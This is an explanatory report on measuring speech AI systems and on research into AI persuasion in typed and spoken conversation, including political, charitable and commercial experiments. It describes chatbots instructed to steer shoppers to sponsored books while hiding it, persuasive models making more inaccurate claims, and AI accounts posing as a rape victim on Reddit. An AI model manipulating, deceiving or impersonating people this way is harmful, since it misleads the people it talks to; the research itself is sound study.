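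Scores on small subsets are much less certain. On Full-Duplex-Bench's 55 backchannel samples, a score of 70% has a margin of error of 12 points. Testers need four times as many items to halve the margin.

The formula also requires the items to be independent. Suppose the 500 questions cover only 50 calls, with ten questions each. A system that misunderstands a call tends to miss several questions about it. If the correlation between questions on the same call is 0.3, the 500 questions carry as much information as about 135 independent ones, and the margin grows to almost 8 points. Mangla therefore calculates intervals from whole scenarios, and also corrects for testing 23 systems at once, since a few may score well by luck. Margins of error do not account for a biased judge model or an unrealistic synthetic voice, however many items the test has.

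### Ceilings set by human disagreement

Listeners often disagree about tone, which limits what a score can mean. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0.5 if two people agree on 90% of calls but would have agreed on 80% by chance. For the six listeners in Jeon and colleagues' study, a version of kappa for several raters was 0.67 overall and 0.365 for judgements of age.

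Suppose one annotator labels every clip in an emotion test, and a second annotator would choose the same label 75% of the time. A system that judged voices as well as the second annotator would score 75%. A system that scored 90% would not necessarily understand callers better, because it might have learned the first annotator's habits. Combining several listeners' labels reduces this problem, but some clips are ambiguous to everyone.

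Errors in a test's reference transcripts similarly limit how well an accurate recogniser can score. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) found likely errors in 40% of the clips in VoxPopuli, a popular test made from European Parliament speeches. These errors affect about 3% of the words, so a recogniser that wrote down exactly what the speakers said would have a word error rate of roughly 3%.

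### Exposure to test items

Some recognisers reproduce those errors. In one example, a speaker says "Thank you Mr. President" but the official transcript leaves out the thanks. Lebryk and colleagues, who also work at Hume AI, found that the highest-scoring open models often gave the official wording of such passages. Some filled in numbers that the researchers had silenced in the recording.

The models usually transcribed the words spoken when the voice was unfamiliar, but again reproduced the errors in the official transcripts when a synthetic voice copied one of the test's speakers. They had apparently learned to recognise the benchmark by its sound. In a commonly used copy of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data.

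Test material sometimes appears in the training data itself. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes a published recogniser whose documentation lists a test set among its training data. The paper also cites a finding that two-thirds of the test sentences in LibriSpeech appear in text commonly used to train language models.

Exposure to test questions during training doesn't always raise scores. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) removed the exposed questions from three spoken question sets and found no significant fall in accuracy, with one exception. Seeing a question's text in a huge training set may matter less than training on the same speakers and transcription habits, which Lebryk and colleagues detected.

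New recordings offer a better check. Lebryk and colleagues collected parliamentary speeches from June 2026, after the models' training had ended. Private test sets also help, but outsiders can't inspect them for errors.

### Long conversations

Most speech tests are short. Mangla scores only an agent's first response, and Li and colleagues report tone scores only for dialogues of up to four turns. τ-Voice, however, runs whole service calls. Short tests can miss problems that build up. Ayllon and colleagues found that some speech generators that did well on short passages drifted from their original voice or pace in longer ones.

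A test that uses long recordings may not measure long-term understanding. Foo and colleagues cut clips into two to five pieces and found that only 3.0–4.2% of the questions that required audio needed more than one piece. The true share is probably higher, because they counted a question as answerable from one piece if any piece led to the right answer. With five pieces, a model guessing at random among four options would get at least one right answer 76% of the time. In *LongAudioSpan*, models that can't take in a whole recording receive a shortened one, so a low score may reflect a limit on input length.

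These gaps matter for persuasion because an agent that spent 20 minutes learning which arguments persuaded a customer could get the same score on a short test as one that learned nothing about the customer.

### Making two scores comparable

For the renewal company to compare the two agents, both suppliers would have to report:

- The exact version of the system, its reasoning setting, any second model it used and how long it took to reply.
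- The full instructions. *AU-Harness* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio models, publishes its prompts, some of which tell the model to answer directly while others have it write out the transcription first.
- The version of the test, the number of items and speakers, and whether the speech was recorded or synthetic, with its accents and noise.
- The scores for guessing, for the question alone and for the transcript with the same language model, along with human performance.
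- The scoring rule and, if a judge model applied it, how well that judge agrees with human listeners on the quality in question.
- The margin of error, how the testers handled related items, and how much results varied between repeated runs.
- When the test became public, and the score on recordings made after the system's training ended.

Ayllon and colleagues recommend separate scores for separate abilities because no system they tested ranked first on all of them. The renewal company would want to know how often an agent mishears a price, talks over a customer or takes a doubtful "fine" as consent. If the suppliers can't provide those figures, the company could record a few hundred calls with its customers' permission and test both agents on the same recordings.

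## How AI persuades in conversation

Almost all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from text. In every experiment described below, participants typed to a chatbot and read its replies, so the figures may not hold for an AI speaking by phone.

### Measuring persuasion

Most experiments on changing political attitudes follow the same steps:

1. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as one about tax or immigration, on a scale from 0 to 100.
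2. Software assigns each participant at random to a persuasion group or a control group.
3. The persuasion group chats with an AI that has instructions to argue for the statement. The control group has no such conversation, or chats with an AI about something neutral.
4. Both groups rate the statement again.

Persuasive impact is the difference between the two groups at the end:

persuasive impact = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group

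For example, both groups might start with an average rating of 40 for a proposal to raise fuel tax. At the end, the persuasion group averages 52 and the control group 43. The impact is 9 points rather than 12, because the control group rose 3 points without hearing any argument. Answering the question once may have made people think about it.

An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that one person in five moved by 45 and the rest didn't move. It also doesn't measure whether the arguments were true or whether anyone will act differently afterwards.

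### What makes an AI more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran this kind of experiment with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The main results were:

| Change | Effect on persuasive impact, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 (GPT-4o), +3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
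| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differed only in post-training, the training a developer does after a model has learned to predict text. The gap between them was larger than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

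The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Teaching open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect, but using a reward model to choose replies worked. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the impact of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Someone without access to a leading company's best model could therefore still build a persuasive chatbot. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average from the same method.

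Each chatbot also received one of eight instructions. "Be as persuasive as you can" produced an impact of 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (starting by drawing out the listener's views), did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

The most persuasive methods tended to make the chatbots less accurate. An automatic fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. A model that has to produce many facts may run short of true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive,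 so the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people.

The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed with the statement. Nearly 30% of the claims they generated were inaccurate. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

### Comparison with human experts

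The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included them in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies with either a person or a commercial model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without being told which. The models were instructed to use facts and evidence.

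The human persuaders included the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. There were also 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The results, in points, were:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive impact | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
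| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had good reasons to try hard. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did compared with the AI. The best of them won £1,000.

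Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their impact rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. (The table's 4.6 compares the uncoached debaters with the AI's average across three experiments.)

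No individual debater matched the AI's average. The highest estimate for any debater was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the first two experiments. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

The set-up may have favoured the AI. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. Canvassers who are persuasive in person may also be less persuasive when typing. The experiments show that the AI was better at persuading strangers in typed conversation, which is a narrower skill than persuasion in general.

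In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants who had talked to the AI were more likely to give, and those who did gave larger amounts.

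In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. About two-thirds of those in the first three experiments rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

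The published plan for the experiments did not include the follow-up. Still, a difference that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. The remaining difference is much smaller than the effect people usually quote, so a campaign that talked to voters once, several months before an election, would keep little of what it gained.

### Slowing the AI down

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to about 55 words per reply and made it wait an average of 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

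When the AI was limited to writing as little and as slowly as some of the world's best debaters, who had hours of preparation and coaching, it was still as persuasive as they were but had no detectable advantage over them.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, but only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them.

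This is good evidence that volume matters, but there are several reasons to be careful with it:

- The restriction changed the length of the replies and the delay together. A person who waits a minute and a half has more time to think of objections, so some of the lost impact may come from the delay.
- The 89% describes averages for 13 groups. It doesn't mean that the number of claims predicts whether a particular person will change their mind.
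- Nobody knows why more claims would persuade people. Each one might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener. People may also take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.
- Extra claims seem to be worth less and less. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim went with an increase of 0.3 points. At that rate, losing 25 claims should have cost the slowed AI 7.5 points, but it lost 4.2.

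Another explanation is that AI sounds more certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered quiz questions while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to steer them towards a particular answer. People followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the humans 59.9%. Claude's advantage was larger when arguing for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's language expressed more conviction. In the 2026 experiments, however, the AI used fewer words expressing certainty or emphasis than the human persuaders, so conviction can't easily explain its lead there.

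Listeners in the 2026 experiments were poor at filtering out false claims. They were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Differences between models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) makes claim density look less convincing as a general rule. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American issues, a higher minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Their main measure was the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so it isn't comparable with persuasive impact on a 0 to 100 scale.

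Their first experiment, in August 2025, compared four chatbots with campaign advertisements. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier study, after adjusting for differences between the participants. The advertisements lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. The chatbots may have been more persuasive partly because people spent more time with them.

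In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models. Each argued against the participant's existing view, under either a simple instruction to persuade or the instruction to use facts and evidence from the 2025 study. The effects, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Simple instruction | Instruction to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
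| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over both instructions, Claude came first and Grok last, as in the first experiment. But GPT-5 scored highest under the simple instruction and lowest under the other one. The margins of error are roughly 5 to 11 points, so the exact order in each column is uncertain. A company that tried only one instruction could still badly underestimate how persuasive its model can be, which matters for the risk thresholds discussed under safety testing.

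Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate the use of ten strategies in 4,790 of the conversations. Citing named sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people's views changed. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant phone a state representative, had the strongest relationship. This doesn't show that calls to action persuade people, since a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person has already started to agree.

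These results don't refute the claim-density explanation, because the raters looked for sources and numbers, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted every claim that could be checked. GPT-5's poor result does show that telling a model to use more facts can backfire, but the reason isn't clear.

### Steering a purchase

Influencing which novel someone picks is presumably easier than changing their mind about immigration. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to a shopping chatbot. The software randomly labelled one book in five as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

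| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

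The effect came from instructing the chatbot to promote certain books, since talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The warning and the labels reduced the effect of that instruction by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. People scored low on identifying promoted books mainly because most of them didn't notice any promotion. In the third condition, only 22.3% thought the chatbot had been biased.

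The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the way they described the other books better predicted what people chose. People were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot gave warnings about the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. A renewal agent could do much the same, without saying anything false, by describing the expensive plan with enthusiasm and mentioning the cheaper one only briefly.

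Participants could also take $1 instead of their book. Those the chatbot had steered kept the book about as often as the others. After Salvi and colleagues told them about the promotion, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points. Most were apparently content with their choice, but this was an easy test because they weren't spending their own money and one well-reviewed novel is often as good as another. People may be harder to steer when they choose a mortgage. But the sponsored books were picked at random, and a real shop could make steering easier by promoting whichever product suited each customer best.

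### Adapting to the listener

The shopping chatbots often presented sponsored books as a good match for what the customer had said. Adaptive persuasion is persuasion that changes in response to the listener during the conversation. It works as a loop:

1. Infer the listener's view. A customer types to his broadband provider, "I don't use it enough to justify the price," so the system concludes that cost is his main concern.
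2. Choose an argument. The system offers him a discount.
3. Observe the reply. He answers, "It's not really the money. It cuts out every evening."
4. Revise. The system drops the discount and offers to send an engineer.

A manipulative agent could use the same loop to find out which promise would stop him from leaving.

The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. Conversations persuaded people more than a 200-word message did, which fits the idea that the loop as a whole works, but a conversation also gives the AI room for more arguments. The best evidence for step 2 is the reward model, which chose each reply based on the conversation so far and made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. Some of that gain may come from picking replies that would persuade anyone, as the chosen replies contained more factual claims on average.

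For step 1, researchers have mostly tested information that the AI receives in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons and, in some versions, details such as age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point.

That result counts against the idea that a file of personal data gives an AI great power over someone. It is also often taken as a sign that fears about personalised persuasion are exaggerated, but the experiment didn't measure the value of adapting during a conversation. The models without the file could also read and respond to everything the participant typed, so the experiment measured only what the file added. If a customer explains his objection in his second message, knowing his age may add little.

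Steps 3 and 4 have the weakest evidence. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, replying directly to what the person had said was associated with larger changes in attitude. In the book experiment, people chose sponsored books more often when the descriptions were personalised. Neither study assigned these strategies at random, so the results may partly reflect that people who were easier to persuade gave the chatbot more to respond to.

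Researchers could directly measure the benefit of responding to each participant by comparing two groups whose conversations have the same length and number of claims. The AI would respond to what each participant wrote in one group, and follow a script that had persuaded somebody else in the other. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

Adapting may also matter less in text. An AI that can fit 37 claims into a conversation has a fair chance of including the right one without knowing which it is. Speech may allow only a few claims, which would give a system more reason to choose them carefully.

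### The dispute over real-world influence

The people in these experiments were paid to take part, and in the two Hackenburg studies they typically gave the AI their attention for 9 to 14 minutes. Simon argues that getting this attention is the difficult part of persuasion. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48–75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The chatbot's conversations cost almost nothing, but the cost of reaching people limits the saving.

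The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to run both Hackenburg studies, similarly notes that it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues add that messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. A weak advertisement that millions see may therefore have more influence than a very persuasive chatbot that few people talk to.

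Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, rates AI's ability to persuade, in the broad sense, as somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. He accepts that AI beat the experts in the experiments but objects that the donations were fractions of a pound. He gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world. This is reasonable, but it rests on an overall impression, and successful persuasion is often hard to see. For example, when the shopping chatbots openly pushed people towards certain books, fewer than a quarter of those people noticed any bias.

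Linch also suggests that experiments might underestimate how persuasive AI can be, because most researchers would not be allowed to test the lies a fraudster could use. Researchers in Zurich did test such lies when they secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts sometimes posed as people such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, and they did better than about 98% of human users.

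Repeated contact could make the real effect larger or smaller. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day might come to trust it, and many small effects might add up. But in Liu and colleagues' quiz, people followed Claude less as the questions went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not decline. Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time, so people may have learned to distrust it. It would be harder to notice an assistant misleading people about one subject if it was right about nearly everything else.

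Much of the disagreement depends on who is trying to persuade whom. Simon's argument is strongest for political campaigns, which have to find voters and hold their interest, and much weaker for companies whose customers come to them. People who ask a chatbot to recommend a book, or who need to renew their broadband, have already given it their attention.

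## What changes when AI persuasion is spoken

If the broadband provider's agent phones the customer instead of typing to him, he hears its arguments rather than reading them. He also hears a synthetic voice in a call that a person might once have made, and the system can change its delivery to suit him. Any of these changes could make persuasion stronger or weaker, so researchers have to separate three questions:

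- Does speech persuade people more than text, when the AI and its arguments are the same?
- Does an AI voice persuade people more than a human voice?
- Does adapting the voice to the listener add anything?

Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, an AI caller that is less persuasive than a human caller may still be more persuasive than the same AI in a chat window.

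### Speech compared with text

Earlier comparisons of text and voice agents had mixed results, according to *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), an Amsterdam study. Synthetic speech quality may explain some of the differences, so the study compared two voices with text. Its 212 participants interacted with an agent that recommended a camera in writing, in a standard synthetic voice, or in a voice whose prosody matched what the listener already knew.

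People do this kind of matching all the time by stressing what is new to the listener. If the customer asks which plan is cheapest, a well-matched answer is "The *basic* plan is cheapest", because the name of the plan is the new part. An agent that stressed "cheapest" would sound as if it had missed the question.

Participants who heard the matched voice had a better opinion of the camera's brand than those who read text. They also found the agent more human-like and its advice more personal, and in the statistical analysis these impressions accounted for the better opinion. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that voice and text differed in effect, because the experimenters controlled which voice people heard but not their impressions of the agent, and someone who already likes the camera may see the agent more favourably.

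The reported advantage of the voice with matched prosody is over text, not over the standard voice. If the three groups were the same size, each had about 70 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would miss a real difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that a good voice can work better than text when an agent recommends a product, but little evidence that matching the prosody caused the advantage.

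Speech also changes what the listener contributes. In 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent, students who spoke used more words and repeated themselves more than those who typed, but explored a wider range of ideas. A customer who explains himself at length gives an AI agent more to respond to but leaves it less time to make its case. The analysis didn't measure whether students changed their minds, so it can't show which effect matters more for persuasion.

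### AI voices compared with human voices

In 2024 OpenAI tested the voice of GPT-4o on more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants listened to a recorded clip or held a spoken conversation, with either the AI or a person doing the talking. OpenAI then measured how far they had moved in a hypothetical choice between parties:

| Format | AI's effect as a share of the human effect | AI's effect a week later |
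|---|---|---|
| Recorded clip | 78% | −0.72% |
| Conversation | 65% | 0.8% |

Talking to the AI moved preferences 65% as much as talking to a person did. OpenAI reported only ratios, without the size of the immediate effects or their margins of error, so the AI may have trailed by several points or by a few tenths of a point. A week later, the AI's effect was close to zero in both formats.

OpenAI classified the model's voice as a low persuasion risk and its text as a medium one. These ratings don't show that text persuades people more than speech, because the tests differed in more than the medium. The text test measured opinions on political topics and compared the AI with articles by professional writers.

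The voice figures are now mostly of historical interest because they come from a 2024 model. In the same text test, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the human writers overall, although it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. By 2026, newer models were beating champion debaters in the typed conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. Voice systems may have improved as much, but the older figures can't show whether they have.

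*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human debt collectors who phoned people behind on consumer loans. The AI callers were substantially less effective than the human ones. The study used a randomised experiment and regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off.

When people took over from the AI six days after the missed payment, they closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than borrowers called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments. This may have been because the AI was less able to get promises that felt binding, according to Marginal Revolution's *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (2025), which reprints the paper's abstract. A customer who tells an AI that he will renew may likewise feel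 free to change his mind.

In the typed donation experiment, by contrast, Claude raised about three times as much as professional canvassers. The difference may be due to the medium or to the task, since giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than repaying a loan. The technology also changed between the two studies. Choi and colleagues' paper appeared in March 2025 and reports on borrowers a year after their calls, so the calls took place before GPT-4o was released.

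In both voice studies, the AI and the human callers could differ in what they said as well as how they sounded. To isolate the voice, researchers have to keep the words fixed. Grow Progress' *Case Study*, an undated test by a company that sells message testing, did this with a recorded political advertisement about prescription drugs. The effects, in points, were:

| What the advertisement changed | Male AI voice | Female AI voice | Male human voice | Female human voice |
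|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to vote Democratic | +9 | +1 | +7 | +9 |
| Trust in Democrats on prescription drugs | +13 | +4 | +7 | +9 |
| Linking Democrats with lower drug prices | +17 | +7 | +15 | +16 |

The male AI voice did at least as well as the human voices, and the female AI voice did much worse. Each result comes from a single voice, so the poor result may be due to one unconvincing recording rather than to female AI voices in general.

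Sounding human may also matter less than expected. Among people who rated recorded scam calls, how persuasive they found the caller predicted whether they would comply, and how human the caller sounded did not improve the prediction, according to Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026).

### Adapting the voice to the listener

Choosing a voice for each listener is worthwhile only if different people respond best to different voices. Grow Progress's results suggested that they do, since men responded most to the male AI voice and women to the human female voice. In a much larger experiment, the gender of the voice made little difference overall.

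The political scientist Ethan Busby and colleagues published this experiment in *PNAS* in 2026. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, they recruited about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025 and had an AI call them. Half the participants discussed national defence spending and half discussed aid to the poor. Software chose a male or female voice at random. Before the call, participants answered three questions on each subject, which the researchers combined into a single score.

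According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, the calls lasted two to three minutes and used a cascade built around GPT-4o, with 14 synthetic voices in various accents. The AI asked for the participant's view and then argued for the opposite one. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, but it didn't introduce itself as one during the call.

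Every voice used the same instructions, so the experiment largely separated the effect of a voice's sound from the effect of the arguments. Even trained actors struggle to separate the two in live conversation. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. People changed their views more on defence than on aid, and women changed theirs more than men did.

On average, the calls moved people towards the AI's position. Век doesn't report by how much. It describes comparing attitudes before and after the call, but doesn't mention a control group that had a neutral conversation. If there was none, part of the shift may have come from answering the same questions twice.

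The comparison between voices doesn't need a control group, because any effect of repeating the questions would be the same for both. It was also probably precise enough to detect a large effect of gender. If each voice gender had about 2,150 listeners, and final ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 typically differed by 20 points from what people's first answers predicted, the margin of error for the difference between genders would be about 1.2 points.

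The team's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, adds that female voices faced "important penalties" when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. Another account describes the same finding as a small drop in an exploratory analysis that needs further testing. Researchers who look at many subgroups will find some differences by chance, so this result deserves less confidence than the main one.

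A voice's tone seems to matter more than its gender. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomised field experiments with 123,946 automated calls to customers. Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a flirtatious one, and plain statements worked better than questions or rhetorical phrasing. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. No voice was best for everyone, as the effects varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend.

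Differences in how customers respond to voices could make it profitable to match voices to customers. Suppose a gentle voice persuades 12% of one group and 8% of another equally large group, and a stern voice does the reverse. Using either voice for everyone would persuade 10% of customers, while using the better voice for each group would persuade 12%. A company would still have to test its matching rule on new customers, because among many combinations of voice, customer and day, some will seem to work by chance.

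A system could also imitate the customer's voice. Marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun, whose work is featured in the University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026), studies timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and loudness. Her team measured how closely entrepreneurs on the television programme *Shark Tank* sounded like the investors they were pitching to. Digital Trends' *Scammers are teaching AI to sound like you* reports a sample of 7,002 pairs, along with 2,091 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.

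Entrepreneurs were more persuasive when their voices resembled the investor's. On Kickstarter, where a speaker addresses many people at once, voices close to the average for the target audience were associated with larger contributions. These are correlations, and two people who sound alike may also share an age, a sex or a home town. Hyun's four experiments with advertisements strengthen the case, since listeners trusted voices like their own more. But listeners can't reply to an advertisement, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a voice system copied a customer's timbre during a call.

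Other kinds of matching have worked less well. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026) asked 388 people to judge the personality of artificial voices. Participants could tell an introverted female voice from an extroverted one, but could not consistently do the same with male voices. Hackney and colleagues also cite a study in which a virtual human giving mental health advice spoke in a more or less extroverted way to match the participant. The matching had no effect on how well the advice worked.

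All these studies compare voices chosen before the conversation began. An adaptive persuader would also change its voice during the conversation, for example by slowing down when the customer starts to sound impatient. The voice models that Li and colleagues tested in WavBench were very poor at adjusting their delivery over several turns, so an adaptive voice built on them might have added little. Newer systems may do better.

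### What speaking speed should do to AI's advantage

In Hackenburg and colleagues' text experiments, the AI wrote far more than the people it competed with. On the phone, it would lose much of that advantage. If both sides talk at an assumed 150 words a minute, the time it takes to say a reply is:

seconds = 60 × words / 150

| | AI | Elite debater |
|---|---|---|
| Words per typed reply | 294 | 54 |
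| Time before the typed reply arrived | Under 1 second | 95 seconds |
| Time to say the same reply | 118 seconds | 22 seconds |

Typing limited the debaters to about 34 words a minute, so they would gain a great deal from being able to talk. The AI's normal reply would take two minutes to say, and few customers would listen to all of it. Its replies came to about 1,900 words per typed conversation and contained about 37 claims, which would take nearly 13 minutes to say even if the listener never spoke.

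If the number of claims is what persuades people, AI's advantage over people should therefore be smaller in speech than in text. This is an untested inference from text experiments, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its size. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each debater's conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a new total of about 4.6. The AI made about eight times as many claims and led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis uses the logarithm of the number of claims, which means that each doubling adds the same amount to persuasive impact. On that assumption:

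predicted AI lead = 4.1 × log(AI claims / human claims) / log(8)

An AI would have a lead of about 1.4 points over a person if it made twice as many claims, and no lead if it made the same number.

The AI could keep more of its lead in speech by being concise. In its long typed replies, it made about one claim every 52 words, compared with one every 60 for the coached debaters. With equal speaking time, that difference would give it a lead of only about 0.3 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to short replies, it made a claim roughly every 29 words. If it spoke that concisely, it would make about twice as many claims as the debaters in the same time. Its lead would therefore be expected to shrink in speech, but not necessarily disappear.

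There are several reasons why even this could be wrong:

- **Claims may not be the whole explanation.** The slowed AI made about 12 claims per typed conversation and the coached debaters fewer than 5, yet they were equally persuasive. By the formula above, the AI should have led by 1.9 points, slightly more than the margin of error allows. The debaters apparently did something else well, and a voice might help them do more of it.
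- **A voice can convey warmth and earn trust.** Human callers may benefit most, if people take a promise to a person more seriously. But an AI can use a voice that resembles the listener's own, and it won't sound tired or irritated on its hundredth call of the day.
- **Listeners have less time to check claims.** A reader can go back over a message or look up a figure before answering. Someone on the phone has to respond almost at once, so false claims may get through more easily. He may also forget most of a rapid list, in which case the extra claims would be wasted.
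- **People also lose time to think.** The debaters had a minute and a half to remember a fact and put it into words. In a call, they would have a second or so. Debaters train for this, but an ordinary sales agent might struggle to match an AI that can produce a relevant figure immediately.
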